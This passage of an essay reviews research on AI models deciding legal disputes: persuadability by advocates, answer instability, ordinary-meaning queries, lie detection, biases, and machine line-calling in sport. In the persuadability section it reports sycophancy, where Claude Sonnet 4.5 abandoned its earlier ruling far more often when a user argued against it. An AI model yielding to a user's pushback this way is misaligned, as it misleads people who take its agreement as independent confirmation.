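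That excuse doesn't work for the Wyoming versions, where the rule depends only on where the accident happened. Judges followed the law more often in those versions than in the South Dakota ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they still made errors. Some were plain mistakes about facts or law, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture. The lean toward plaintiffs is harder to classify, because it could come from a considered view that injured people should be paid in full. But a judge who holds that view is still supposed to apply a cap the legislature enacted.

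The judges also had only fifty minutes alone with the papers. A federal judge facing a technical question like this one would normally have a law clerk prepare a memo on it, and the losing party could appeal. The 52 percent therefore probably understates how often courts get such questions right, though nobody knows by how much.

The small number of scenarios limits the result more seriously. Even if the eight versions were independent, a model that errs in 31 percent of such cases would get all eight right about one time in twenty (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05). But they are not independent, because they all raise the same legal question. Running them hundreds of times would show whether a model answers this problem consistently, but not how it would handle a tax dispute or the builder's written-order clause.

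The models' training data may also have included the experiments. The war-crimes study appeared in 2016 and the accident study circulated from January 2021, well before OpenAI trained GPT-4o or GPT-5. The models clearly did not copy the judges' published behaviour, since they behaved differently, but they could have learned which answer the researchers considered correct. Asking a model whether it has seen a study would not resolve this, because it has no reliable record of its training. A better check would be to write a new accident case set in two other states and test whether the score is still perfect. It may well be, since legal texts document these rules thoroughly.

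Law students made the same formalist choices as GPT-4o, and in the lecture Posner asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because students are unready for the bench due to their inexperience with evidence, procedure and people, not because they follow precedent. The two experiments suggest that if the file in the dispute between the builder and the owner states a rule that settles it, a good model will probably apply that rule, whether the builder is a struggling sole trader or a large firm.

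### A written judgment in Poland

Choosing between Kansas and Nebraska is a small part of deciding cases. In Poland, the National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it must pass a knowledge test and write a judgment in a practice case within two hours. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, under the conditions of the 2025 exam. Each model had the normal time limit and one attempt, and the researchers could not correct its output. But the models could search commentary and past rulings, while the human candidates had to rely on memory.

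On the 50 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 scored 74 percent and Bielik 70 percent. Claude answered 30 before time ran out and got 20 of them right. The examiners were unimpressed because they thought a person with access to the legislation would have scored perfectly.

The models did much worse on the written judgments. To pass, candidates needed 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. The official examiners marked the models' work. The researchers separately had GPT-4o mark it using the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis.

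| Model | Examiners' mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 |

All three models scored zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. They cited nonexistent or irrelevant articles, and GPT-4.1 based part of its reasoning on a problem that was not in the case. Yet the judgments by GPT-4.1 and Claude looked so professional that even the examiners at first thought they were legally sound.

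Claude's order was largely correct, but its reasoning was not. If the examiners had looked only at the result, as the researchers did in the car-accident experiment, Claude would have looked far more capable, so part of the contrast between the two studies comes from what they measured. The models in the Polish study also did well on questions with a fixed answer. On 101 past cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6 percent accuracy on yes-or-no procedural points, such as whether the party appealing had notified the public body. It failed at choosing the relevant provisions and connecting them to the facts in an argument. The car-accident experiment barely tested those skills, because it involved a choice between two states.

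The exam is weak evidence about current models. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet came out in spring 2025, before GPT-5, and AI has advanced a great deal in the year and a half since. Each model wrote only one judgment, in one case. The examiners marked the models' work after the human candidates had finished, so they probably knew that a machine had written it, whereas the panel in Volokh's proposed test would not know. Still, harsh marking would not explain a gap between 8 points and 50, or why all three models scored zero out of 30.

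Newer tests try to measure more than whether a machine follows a rule. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark published in October, treats both rigid application of rules and unjustified use of discretion as failures of legal judgment. This is a harder test than the car accident case, in which a purely formalist machine can get full marks.

### Why the error rates of legal products remain unknown

These experiments tested general-purpose models. Courts and arbitrators buy products that add their own instructions, search systems and checks to such models, so a product can perform better or worse than the model it is built on. Guha and colleagues (2026) observe that the error rates of legal AI products remain largely unknown. One exception is a preregistered study, cited by Karp and colleagues, that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in three commercial research tools, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw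 AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. But those tools look up law for lawyers, and the companies have changed them since the study. There is no comparable public figure for products that draft decisions, including the AI Arbitrator and Learned Hand.

Commercial caution explains some of this, since a company gains little by publishing its mistakes while its competitors don't publish theirs. Measuring the error rate is also expensive, because someone has to establish the right answer in each test case. A company cannot simply hand that job to another model. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o gave 85 points to a judgment worth 8, even though it had been given the correct analysis. Expert lawyers have to do the marking, or at least check that an automatic marker agrees with them, and repeat this when an update changes the product.

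Ordinary use won't reveal how often machines make mistakes either. Most losing parties never appeal, and those who do may have lost because of a human's mistake. Courts don't normally correct errors of law in arbitration, so those errors leave no public record. Case files are often confidential, which keeps outside researchers from comparing a product's drafts with the evidence.

One proposal is a testing facility that the courts control. Courts already have what a good test needs: real files, judges who can mark the software's drafts, and cases that no company has seen. They could keep the test cases secret so that developers couldn't tune products to them, and rerun the test before accepting an update. They could also have judges decide some of the same cases without the software, because a 5 percent error rate would be alarming if judges err in 1 percent of such cases but welcome if they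 err in 15 percent.

The facility would need many more cases than the experiments have used. To show with 95 percent confidence that a product errs in fewer than one case in a hundred, the courts would have to test it on about 300 cases and find no mistakes. They would need another 300 for each kind of dispute where it might perform differently, since a product that reads construction contracts well may misread employment law.

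## When judges themselves would disagree, what decides the machine's answer?

Researchers can count a program's mistakes only if they know the right answers. They could give GPT-5 a perfect score on the car accident because they knew which state's law applied. In a hard case, competent lawyers who know the facts and the law still disagree about who should win, so nobody can mark the machine's answer right or wrong. Researchers can still check what the answer depends on. In the experiments so far, it depended partly on who wrote the arguments, sometimes on whose argument came first, and sometimes on chance.

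To study hard cases, researchers usually use appeals on which the judges split. American federal appeals typically go to three judges, so a dissent means that experts who studied the same file reached opposite conclusions. A split is an imperfect sign of difficulty, because a judge may dissent from a fairly clear result for political reasons, and three judges may happen to agree on a difficult case. But it lets researchers collect hundreds of cases without rating the difficulty themselves.

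In the builder's claim, judges might disagree about whether the owner's reply, "Fine, do what you have to", was a written order for the retaining wall. One might say it was, because the owner was answering a warning about the slope, while another might say it wasn't, because the owner mentioned neither a wall nor a price.

### The same question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 questions from American appeals on which the judges had disagreed. They used an OpenAI model, o1, to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and to change the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. They then asked three leading models of 2024 each question 20 times, with the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each word is, set to zero.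 Most users would expect a model to give the same answer every time at that setting.

When asked each question 20 times, Claude 3.5 named each party the winner at least once on 10.6 percent of the questions, compared with 43.0 percent for GPT-4o and 50.4 percent for Gemini 1.5. The cause may be as minor as servers rounding numbers slightly differently, but the companies don't publish enough for outsiders to tell. The percentages overstate how often luck would decide a real dispute, because a single differing answer made a question count as unstable, and the answers to many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions were close to unanimous.

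A legal expert then read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. In each pair, the model had weighed the same considerations differently. One question, for example, depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models found that it did in some runs and didn't in others. An arbitrator who reads a single draft award would therefore not know that running the model again could produce an equally sound draft for the other side.

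Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his post after deciding a child custody matter by tossing a coin. The comparison is a little harsh, because litigants' outcomes already depend partly on which judge they draw, and judges can't be tested for consistency by giving them the same case 20 times, since they would remember it. Still, a party who draws a strict judge at least gets that judge's view of the case, while a party who loses on the one run in three that goes the other way does not.

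### Four advocates and twenty judges

Fuller's account of adjudication guarantees each side the chance to argue its case, which assumes that argument might change the result. A judge whose mind nobody can change denies the parties a real hearing, but a judge who always follows the better advocate lets the lawyers decide the case, often in favor of the party that could afford the better one. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how models handle this dilemma.

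The experiment used 15 split decisions, five from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's American collection and the five most recent from each of two courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and the Irish Supreme Court. Four models of differing ability served as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200 arguments. The judges were 20 configurations of large and small models, often the same model run once with more reasoning and once with less. In each of about 24,000 trials, a judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and had to name the winner.

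Because the advocates were randomly assigned to sides, each would win about half the time if only the merits mattered. Persuadability is how far an advocate's win rate is from one half. If two advocates win *m₁* and *m₂* of their *n* trials, the judge's persuadability is |*m₁* − *m₂*| / 2*n*. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the score is 0.25. The maximum is 0.5.

Every configuration could be persuaded to some degree. Averaged over all pairings of advocates, the stronger one won 58 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the configuration. In the most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63 to just over 90 percent of the time. The table gives that last figure for five of the configurations and for two follow-up tests, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

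| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins, most lopsided pairing | Winner changed when the order was reversed | Switched after reading only the other side's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

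A win rate of 67 percent means that if the two sides swapped advocates, the winner would change in at least a third of the cases. With DeepSeek-chat as judge, the winner would change in about four out of five.

GPT-5 nano had the lowest score, which could mean either that it was the most independent judge or that it couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one and so didn't favour the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis suspected the latter. To check, they had each model decide the cases without arguments, then decide again after reading only an argument for the side it had rejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in 7 percent of these trials and GPT-5 nano in 82 percent. The large commercial models apparently resist good advocates because they form a view of the case, while GPT-5 nano seems to have been close to guessing.

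Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a different weakness. It switched in 11 percent of trials when given only the facts and the opposing argument, but in 55 percent when the conversation also contained its own earlier decision and the argument came as the user's response to it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training a model to be helpful. An arbitrator who argued with such a model could mistake its agreement for confirmation. GPT-5.1 switched slightly less often when the conversation included its earlier decision. That is mildly reassuring about the AI Arbitrator, which runs on OpenAI's models and lets the human arbitrator comment on its analysis before it drafts the award.

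The study included no human judges, so we can't tell from it whether 67 percent is more or less than a first-rate barrister gains in a real courtroom. It also used only fifteen cases, and all three companies behind the large commercial models have since released stronger ones. Suttle and Lillis regard how much persuadability to accept as a political question, because it concerns how a justice system should treat people who argue their cases badly.

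### The order of the arguments

In the trials that paired GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments and kept everything else the same. This changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the judge. Fewer than half of the configurations consistently favoured the first or the second position, so a preference for whoever speaks first or last explains only some of the changes.

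Some of these changes may reflect the same instability that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found. Suttle and Lillis think order had its own effect, because nearly all the models were more consistent when they decided the cases without arguments. But the comparison isn't quite fair. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer in 92 percent of the trials without arguments, and two runs of such a model can disagree nearly 15 percent of the time by chance (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), which is more than the 11 percent in the order test. Order does seem to have mattered for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer 97 percent of the time. Chance accounts for at most about 6 percent, but 18 percent of its results changed. Running the same arguments twice in the same order would have separated the effect of order from chance for every model.

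### Law or eloquence

An advocate can win by finding a point the opponent missed or by making the same point in better prose, and only the first gives the judge something new to weigh. To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis ran the experiment with and without a summary of the real case's arguments for the advocates to use. If the weaker advocates were losing because they overlooked good points, the summary should have helped them catch up.

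The summary helped a little. Persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 configurations, though no single change was statistically significant. Suttle and Lillis also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself, with only one side seeing the summary. Across four different judges, the side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, by margins of 51 to 68 percent of trials. So legal content has some effect, but the stronger advocates kept most of their advantage even when the weaker ones had the same points to work with.

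That advantage could still come from good lawyering, such as tying a point more closely to the facts. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and picked the one in each pair they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, when guessing would have produced about 90. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. But the model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, and neither graduate did.

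The models were evidently responding to something that the graduates did not value. One possibility is the number of arguments, although its effect differed between models. All four configurations of Qwen, a Chinese open model, favoured the advocate who made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. A lawyer who knew which model would read the file could add or cut arguments to suit it.

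### What should change the result for the builder

Suppose software first rules for the owner, on the ground that "Fine, do what you have to" was too vague to be an order. The builder's lawyer then changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Should the result change? |
|---|---|
| The software reads the same file again | No |
| The builder's statement comes before the owner's | No |
| The lawyer improves the prose but adds no point | No |
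| The lawyer argues that the owner lost the clause's protection by silently watching the work go on | It may, if the law and the evidence support the argument |
| The lawyer shows that the owner paid for two earlier extras ordered in equally vague emails | It may, because this bears on what the parties meant by an order |

A program could pass the first three tests by never changing its answer, but it would also ignore the last two changes, and the builder's hearing could not affect the outcome.

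An argument that changes the result should also change the part of the reasons it addresses. If the argument about the owner's silence wins the case, the new award should rest on that silence. If the new award instead finds the email clear enough, although nobody said anything new about the email, that suggests something other than the argument changed the result.

An arbitrator could run the file ten times in each order before relying on a draft. If all twenty results favoured the owner, it would be unlikely that chance or order had decided the matter. If twelve favoured the owner and eight the builder, the question would be close for this model, and the arbitrator should decide it from the contract and the emails instead of adopting the majority result. A majority vote among runs makes the output steadier, but the twelve runs may all share the same mistake.

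### Asking a model what a word means

Some judges want to use a model only to find out what a word ordinarily means, much as they would use a dictionary. In *Snell* (2024), a federal appeals court heard an insurance dispute over a trampoline that the policyholder had installed in the ground. The policy covered liability arising from landscaping, but the court decided the case without settling whether installing the trampoline counted as landscaping. One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, wrote in a separate opinion that a clerk had asked ChatGPT this question and it had answered yes. In the passages reprinted in *Judge Suggests Courts Should Consider Using "AI-Powered Large Language Models"*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Newsom proposes only that judges consider whether such models might help.

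Newsom argues that language models learn from an enormous quantity of ordinary writing, so their answers should reflect how people use words. Using them costs far less than running a survey. A judge can also publish the exact question and answer, whereas judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, on whose work Newsom drew, make a similar argument for using the models to interpret contracts. They consider the models a workable tool for courts and parties with little money, but leave the final decision to the judge.

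Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, tested these claims on the proponents' examples. They put Newsom's questions to GPT-3.5 and got the opposite answer about the trampoline. Over 1,000 repetitions, Newsom's wording produced "yes" about twice as often as "no". When they began with "whats landscaping mean?" instead of asking for the "ordinary meaning", "no" came up six times as often as "yes". A model writes one word at a time and each word influences the next, so even the word "typically" in its definition made it much less likely to exclude the trampoline.

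In another example, millions of dollars under a prenuptial agreement depended on whether a couple's first or second divorce petition marked the end of the marriage. The model that Arbel and Hoffman used preferred "second" by more than 100 to 1. A later OpenAI model preferred "first" by more than 2 to 1, but switched to "second" when the sentence referred to "the date of the" filing instead of "the" filing.

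Newsom deals with such variation by repeating the question. In *Deleon*, later in 2024, the issue was whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom asked three models ten times each what the phrase meant, and found that the answers varied in wording but had a common core, the use of tangible force. Arbel and Hoffman likewise recommend checking one model against another. Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that repetition deals with randomness, but object that agreement doesn't show that an answer is accurate. When they turned the prenuptial question into multiple choice, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 agreed almost perfectly because both picked option A regardless of its content.

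They call this second difficulty the epistemic gap. A perfectly repeatable answer is useful only if there is evidence that it measures what the court wants to know, and getting that evidence requires comparing the answer with something outside the model. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams compared GPT-3.5's answers about statutory terms with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. Three of the four ways of asking gave results that differed significantly from the survey.

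The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky tested Claude against Supreme Court decisions. Claude agreed with the Court in 27 of 37 cases, and Unikowsky often found Claude more convincing in the other ten. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that when he prefers Claude's answer to the Court's, his own judgment has become the standard. This is Volokh's persuasion test with a single evaluator, who knew which opinion the machine had written.

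These reversals are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, since most come from GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries, and GPT-4 was already less sensitive to the order of the options. Models may also be safer to rely on for a narrower task. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) describes research in which models used earlier court decisions to explain legal terms, such as "landscaping", about as well as human experts did. But that task involves finding an interpretation courts have already given, and a hard case usually lacks one.

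Even as models improve, their answers will still need to be checked against an outside standard. Until one exists, the best safeguard is to let the parties challenge the answer. If the builder offers a chatbot's reading of "order in writing" as evidence, the owner can rephrase the question and show that the answer changes. The owner can't do this if the arbitrator consults the chatbot privately.

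### When every answer is the same

When the question is what is reasonable, people's answers can serve as the standard for a machine's. Many legal rules require reasonable care or reasonable notice and deliberately leave the amount open. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about such amounts to 26 models from six companies, 20 times each, and asked for a single number without explanation. They also recruited 500 people online, about half of whom answered the same questions while the others gave the amount they considered ideal.

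Two of the questions resembled the builder's case. Models and people gave much the same range of answers when asked how many weeks a building project may reasonably overrun. When asked how much unexpected extra cost is reasonable in a 10,000-dollar building contract, the models tended to give lower figures than people, and at least half of the models' answers were the same number. People's answers typically differed from their median by 500 dollars.

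Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgements fairly well. On most questions the typical answers were close, but the models' answers varied less than people's. Nearly all the models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering, as if the law set that figure. On five questions the models varied more than people did, and one of these also had the largest gap between the typical human and model answers. The median person thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before removal, while the median model answer was 90. American law generally gives the government 90 days to carry out a removal order, so many of the models may have recalled that rule instead of making a judgement.

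The models also gave a longer acceptable wait for a criminal trial than people did (12 weeks against 6) and a lower share of profits for car makers to spend on safety (5 percent against 15). Patel and colleagues think the answers may lean toward governments and companies, but they did not choose the questions to test this. The models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents.

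A model can give different answers when it is run repeatedly on the same close case, yet still tend to agree with competing models across many cases. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, the models agreed with the real courts on 46 to 54 percent of the questions but with one another on 70 to 79 percent. This may be because the summaries favored one side on some questions, or because companies train the models on similar text by similar methods. If similar training is the reason, consulting three models is not like consulting three independent judges.

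Uniform answers treat like cases alike, which is valuable when the shared answer is right, but they also repeat a wrong answer in every case. Suppose 1,000 builders bring claims under the same clause, and the law, correctly read, allows them all. If one judge in ten misreads the clause and the judges share the cases equally, 100 builders wrongly lose. A single program with a one-in-ten chance of misreading the clause makes the same number of errors on average, but it will get either all 1,000 claims right or all 1,000 wrong.

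The judges' errors are also easier to notice, because a builder who loses can point to others who won on the same words. When the program rules against every builder, there is no conflicting decision to point to. One correction to the program fixes every later decision, but someone has to discover the mistake first, and in arbitration the correction would come too late for builders whose awards had already been issued.

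## Can a machine find the facts?

In most experiments on machine judging, researchers supply the facts and the machine decides only the legal question. Real disputes seldom come with agreed facts. A builder and an owner may agree about what a written-order clause means and still disagree about who asked for a retaining wall. Whether a machine can settle such a disagreement depends heavily on the kind of fact. Camera systems can locate where a tennis ball landed to within a few millimetres, but language models detect lies only about as well as people do, which is barely better than chance.

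### More likely than not

The civil standard of proof amounts to a rule that the builder wins when *p*, the probability of the builder's version given the evidence, is greater than 0.5. This threshold treats a wrongful award and a wrongful refusal as equally bad. If a wrongful award does harm *a* and a wrongful refusal does harm *b*, deciding for the claimant does less expected harm when *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.5 when the harms are equal. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 0.9, which is roughly why criminal courts demand much stronger proof.

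A programmer can easily set a threshold, but it is useless unless the machine's probabilities are sound. Of the findings it rates at 60 percent, about 60 in 100 should be true, and a developer can check this only on cases where the truth is known. The probability also has to come from the evidence in the case. Suppose 60 percent of builders' claims for extra work are genuine. A program that relied on this figure alone would find for every builder, whatever evidence the owner produced.

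The wording of the question matters too. A model that has to name the more convincing side will name one even when the evidence is evenly balanced. By law, the builder loses in that case, so an arbitrator should ask whether the builder has proved the claim.

### Reading the documents

Language models are good at organising large files. Given the builder's two hundred emails, a model can produce a dated chronology in minutes and point out where the documents conflict. Suppose the builder states that the owner asked for the wall on 3 May, but a delivery note shows that the stone arrived on 28 April. An arbitrator 150 pages in could easily miss that. The model can also add up the invoices, preferably by running a calculation rather than generating the answer as text. If labour cost 11,400 dollars, stone 5,900 and the hire of a digger 1,700, the total is 19,000, and the builder has to explain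 the other thousand.

The failures are harder to see. A model may miss a photographed handwritten note because the software never converted it to text, and the chronology will still look complete. It may also miss a forgery. If the builder changed the owner's reply from "Fine, do what you have to" to "Fine, build the wall", the altered email would fit the builder's story better than the real one, so a search for contradictions might well miss it. Someone has to compare the email with the owner's copy or the mail provider's records, which a model can recommend but can't do with only the builder's file.

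A false summary may do the most damage, because later steps rely on it. Suppose the software's chronology includes the entry "4 May: owner approves wall by email", although the owner never mentioned a wall in that email. The software then leaves the owner's approval off the list of disputed issues, calculates what the owner owes and drafts an award that cites the approval. The arbitrator may mistake the agreement among these four documents for corroboration, although all four rest on the same misreading. The AI Arbitrator shows the parties its summaries, which is valuable because the owner is the person most likely to object to such an error.

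### What the file leaves out

Some gaps are visible in the documents themselves, such as when an email reads "quote attached" but the file contains no quote. A model can find these by checking every reference against the list of exhibits. A similar check is useful for debt-collection files, where a court knows in advance which papers it needs. Other gaps are visible only to someone who knows how building work goes. A builder worried about a slipping slope would probably have telephoned, so there may be a call record or text messages. If the owner was living in the house, the owner probably watched the wall go up and may have said something to the workers. Models have learned from a lot of writing about such matters and can suggest what to look for.

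Noticing a gap in the evidence helps only if the procedure lets somebody fill it. A judge may be able to order the owner to hand over the text messages, and may draw conclusions if the owner refuses. The AI Arbitrator's rules confine both the software and the human to what the parties submitted. Under such rules, a gap counts against whoever has to prove the point. A builder without a lawyer may never learn that a phone bill would have won the case.

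### Is the witness lying?

The AI Arbitrator excludes live witnesses. Some legal scholars would keep machines out of judicial fact-finding more generally, because they think it takes social skills that AI lacks. A judge who hears the builder and the owner has to follow what they say, adjust each question to the last answer, notice tone and hesitation, and compare all this with experience of how people behave when they are worried about money. Software can label a raised pitch or a facial movement as fear, but these scholars argue that it can't understand the sign because it has never been afraid, and that more computing power won't change this.

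The argument assumes that judges' own experience of emotion helps them recognise the truth, but the evidence for that is poor. Research cited in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) found that people correctly tell lies from truths about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) points out that professionals who assess credibility for a living are also unreliable, despite their confidence.

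Language models do no better. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested how well four of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could classify 700 statements as truthful or deceptive. The statements came from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, interviews with students who denied cheating at a trivia game, and testimony in public trials. The models were right in 54.6 percent of their 39,200 judgements.

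For each judgement, the researchers also gave the model the principles of one of seven theories of deception. Average accuracy ranged only from 50.9 to 58.8 percent across the theories, but the share of statements that the models accepted as true was 32.2 percent under a theory that honest people offer details others can check and 88.1 percent under a theory that people are mostly honest. A developer could therefore make the software accept or reject most testimony through a paragraph of instructions that no party sees, without making it much more accurate.

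Letting AI see and hear speakers hasn't made it a reliable lie detector so far. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports an earlier set of 12 experiments in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged video and audio recordings. Its best accuracy was 57.7 percent. In one experiment, it correctly identified 85.8 percent of lies but only 19.5 percent of truths (Higley, 2025, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*), so it called about four-fifths of the honest people liars. At those rates, if half the speakers in a group were lying, only 52 percent of the people accused would be liars. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model and is now an old one, so this result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

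Programs built to detect lies score higher. Loconte and colleagues pooled 3,653 of them and found an average accuracy of 74.4 percent when half the statements were lies. The difference could decide a civil case. Suppose the other evidence gives the builder's account of a phone call a 40 percent probability of being true, or odds of 2 to 3. If a program has accuracy *A* for both truths and lies, its verdict of "truthful" multiplies those odds by *A*/(1 − *A*). This raises the probability to about 44 percent if the program is 54.6 percent accurate, so the builder still loses, and to about 66 percent if it is 74.4 percent accurate, so the builder wins.

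There are good reasons to doubt that programs would reach 74.4 percent accuracy in a hearing. Only about an eighth of the research reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and the most common task was spotting fake reviews. Accuracy fell by nearly five percentage points when researchers tested a program on a different dataset, and in some studies it fell to chance when the subject of the lies changed. Language models did slightly worse than simpler statistical programs, probably because researchers mostly prompted them instead of training them for the task. Liars also tend to mix their lies with truth, as a builder would by inventing one sentence of a real phone call. The best program in *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), a language model trained on such mixtures, reached 64 percent.

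Markowitz and Levine describe an earlier test in which language models scored much higher, reaching nearly 80 percent on recordings from real trials. But researchers who use trial testimony often infer who lied from the court's decision, as Loconte and colleagues note. A high score may then mean that the model agreed with the court, even when the court believed a liar.

These tests also remove the best ways of catching a liar, which Markowitz and Levine identify as evidence and confessions. If the owner claims to have been abroad when the builder laid the stone, a receipt from the local hardware shop is better evidence of a lie than nervous blinking. A machine that compares each sentence of the testimony with two hundred emails could therefore be useful even if it can't recognise a lie by its wording. The social-skills argument is more convincing when applied to questioning. A witness may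 reveal a contradiction only in answer to the right follow-up question, and a program that scores finished statements doesn't ask questions. Many witnesses who get the facts wrong are honest, and a judge also has to work out how they came to be mistaken.

### Sympathy and prestige

A fact-finder can also favour someone for reasons that have nothing to do with the case. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested language models for two such biases. Under the "virtuous victim" effect, people rate someone as more moral just because someone else has harmed them. Under the halo effect, prestige influences judgements that it shouldn't. Liu gave short stories to DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of ChatGPT 5, changing one detail at a time and aiming for ten valid answers from each model to each version of a story. The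 figures for human judgements come from earlier studies.

| Detail changed | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's tablet | Student's character rated 0.5 points higher out of 9 | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher |
| The employer accused of discrimination is prestigious | Pays 3 times as much | Pays about 1.6 to 3 times as much |
| The embezzler is a doctor instead of a receptionist | Sentence 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
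| The expert witness comes from Ohio State instead of Yale | Death sentence 1.5 points likelier out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |

On average, the effect of sympathy for the victim was about twice as large in the models as in people, while the effects of prestige were mostly smaller. The largest reduction was in the effect of the expert's university, the comparison closest to fact-finding because it concerns how far to rely on a witness.

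Liu also compared ratings of two victims of sexual assault, one of whom had at first consented to intimacy. People rated that victim's character 0.9 points lower. The two ChatGPT versions, the only models to give usable answers to both stories, gave both victims the maximum of 9, so the scale may have been too short to show a difference.

The human and machine figures aren't strictly comparable, because Liu altered the stories so that the models would not recognise them. The models' answers also varied widely between runs. Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and with that much variation, ten runs are too few to measure a bias precisely.

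The result for victims can be reconciled with Posner and Saran's finding that GPT-4o ignored a defendant's sympathetic character, because the tasks were different. GPT-4o was applying a precedent, while Liu's models had to rate a person's character directly. An arbitrator should be wary of asking for such ratings. If a model rates the builder as more trustworthy because the owner refused to pay, the rating rests on the assumption that the builder was owed the money, which is what the arbitrator has to decide.

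### Tennis lines and strike zones

Professional sport has gone furthest in letting machines decide disputed facts. In tennis, several cameras film the ball from different angles. Software calculates the ball's position in each frame, joins the positions into a path and works out which part of the court the ball touched. *ELC How it Works* (2016), a document from the makers of the Hawk-Eye system, reports a mean error of 2.6 millimetres in tests in 2006, measured against a high-speed camera on the court. That figure is old and comes from the company, but the sport's governing body, the International Tennis Federation (ITF), also assesses these systems. It grades them gold, silver or bronze, according to its *Classified Electronic Line Calling Systems*. Its *ELC Evaluation Procedures* (2026) also provides for further checks after approval, whereas no comparable assessment exists for software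 that drafts arbitral awards.

The ATP, which runs the men's professional tour, announced that live electronic calling would cover every line at its tournaments from 2025, replacing line judges. The machine's call is final. At Wimbledon, players can ask for a replay but can't overturn the call, according to Tennisnerd's *New electronic line calling at Wimbledon*.

North America's Major League Baseball (MLB) also lets a machine make the final decision, but a human decides first. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it missed. Under the system that MLB (2025) announced for the 2026 season, the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call. Twelve cameras track the pitch, and the answer takes about 15 seconds. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire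 was right. The umpire must adopt the machine's answer (NBC Sports, *MLB's new ABS challenge system explained*). The AI Arbitrator works the other way round, with the machine drafting and a human making the final decision.

KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* reports that players challenged 10,557 ball and strike calls in the 2026 regular season and that 54 percent of the challenges succeeded. Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so that figure overstates how often umpires are wrong. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reports that players challenged 2.6 percent of calls early in the season, so the machine reversed about 1.4 percent of all calls. The umpires' error rate must be higher than that if any mistakes went unchallenged. Catchers, who have the best view, won 59 percent of their challenges, while batters won only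 49 percent. Any system that relies on the losing side to spot mistakes favours people who are well placed to see them.

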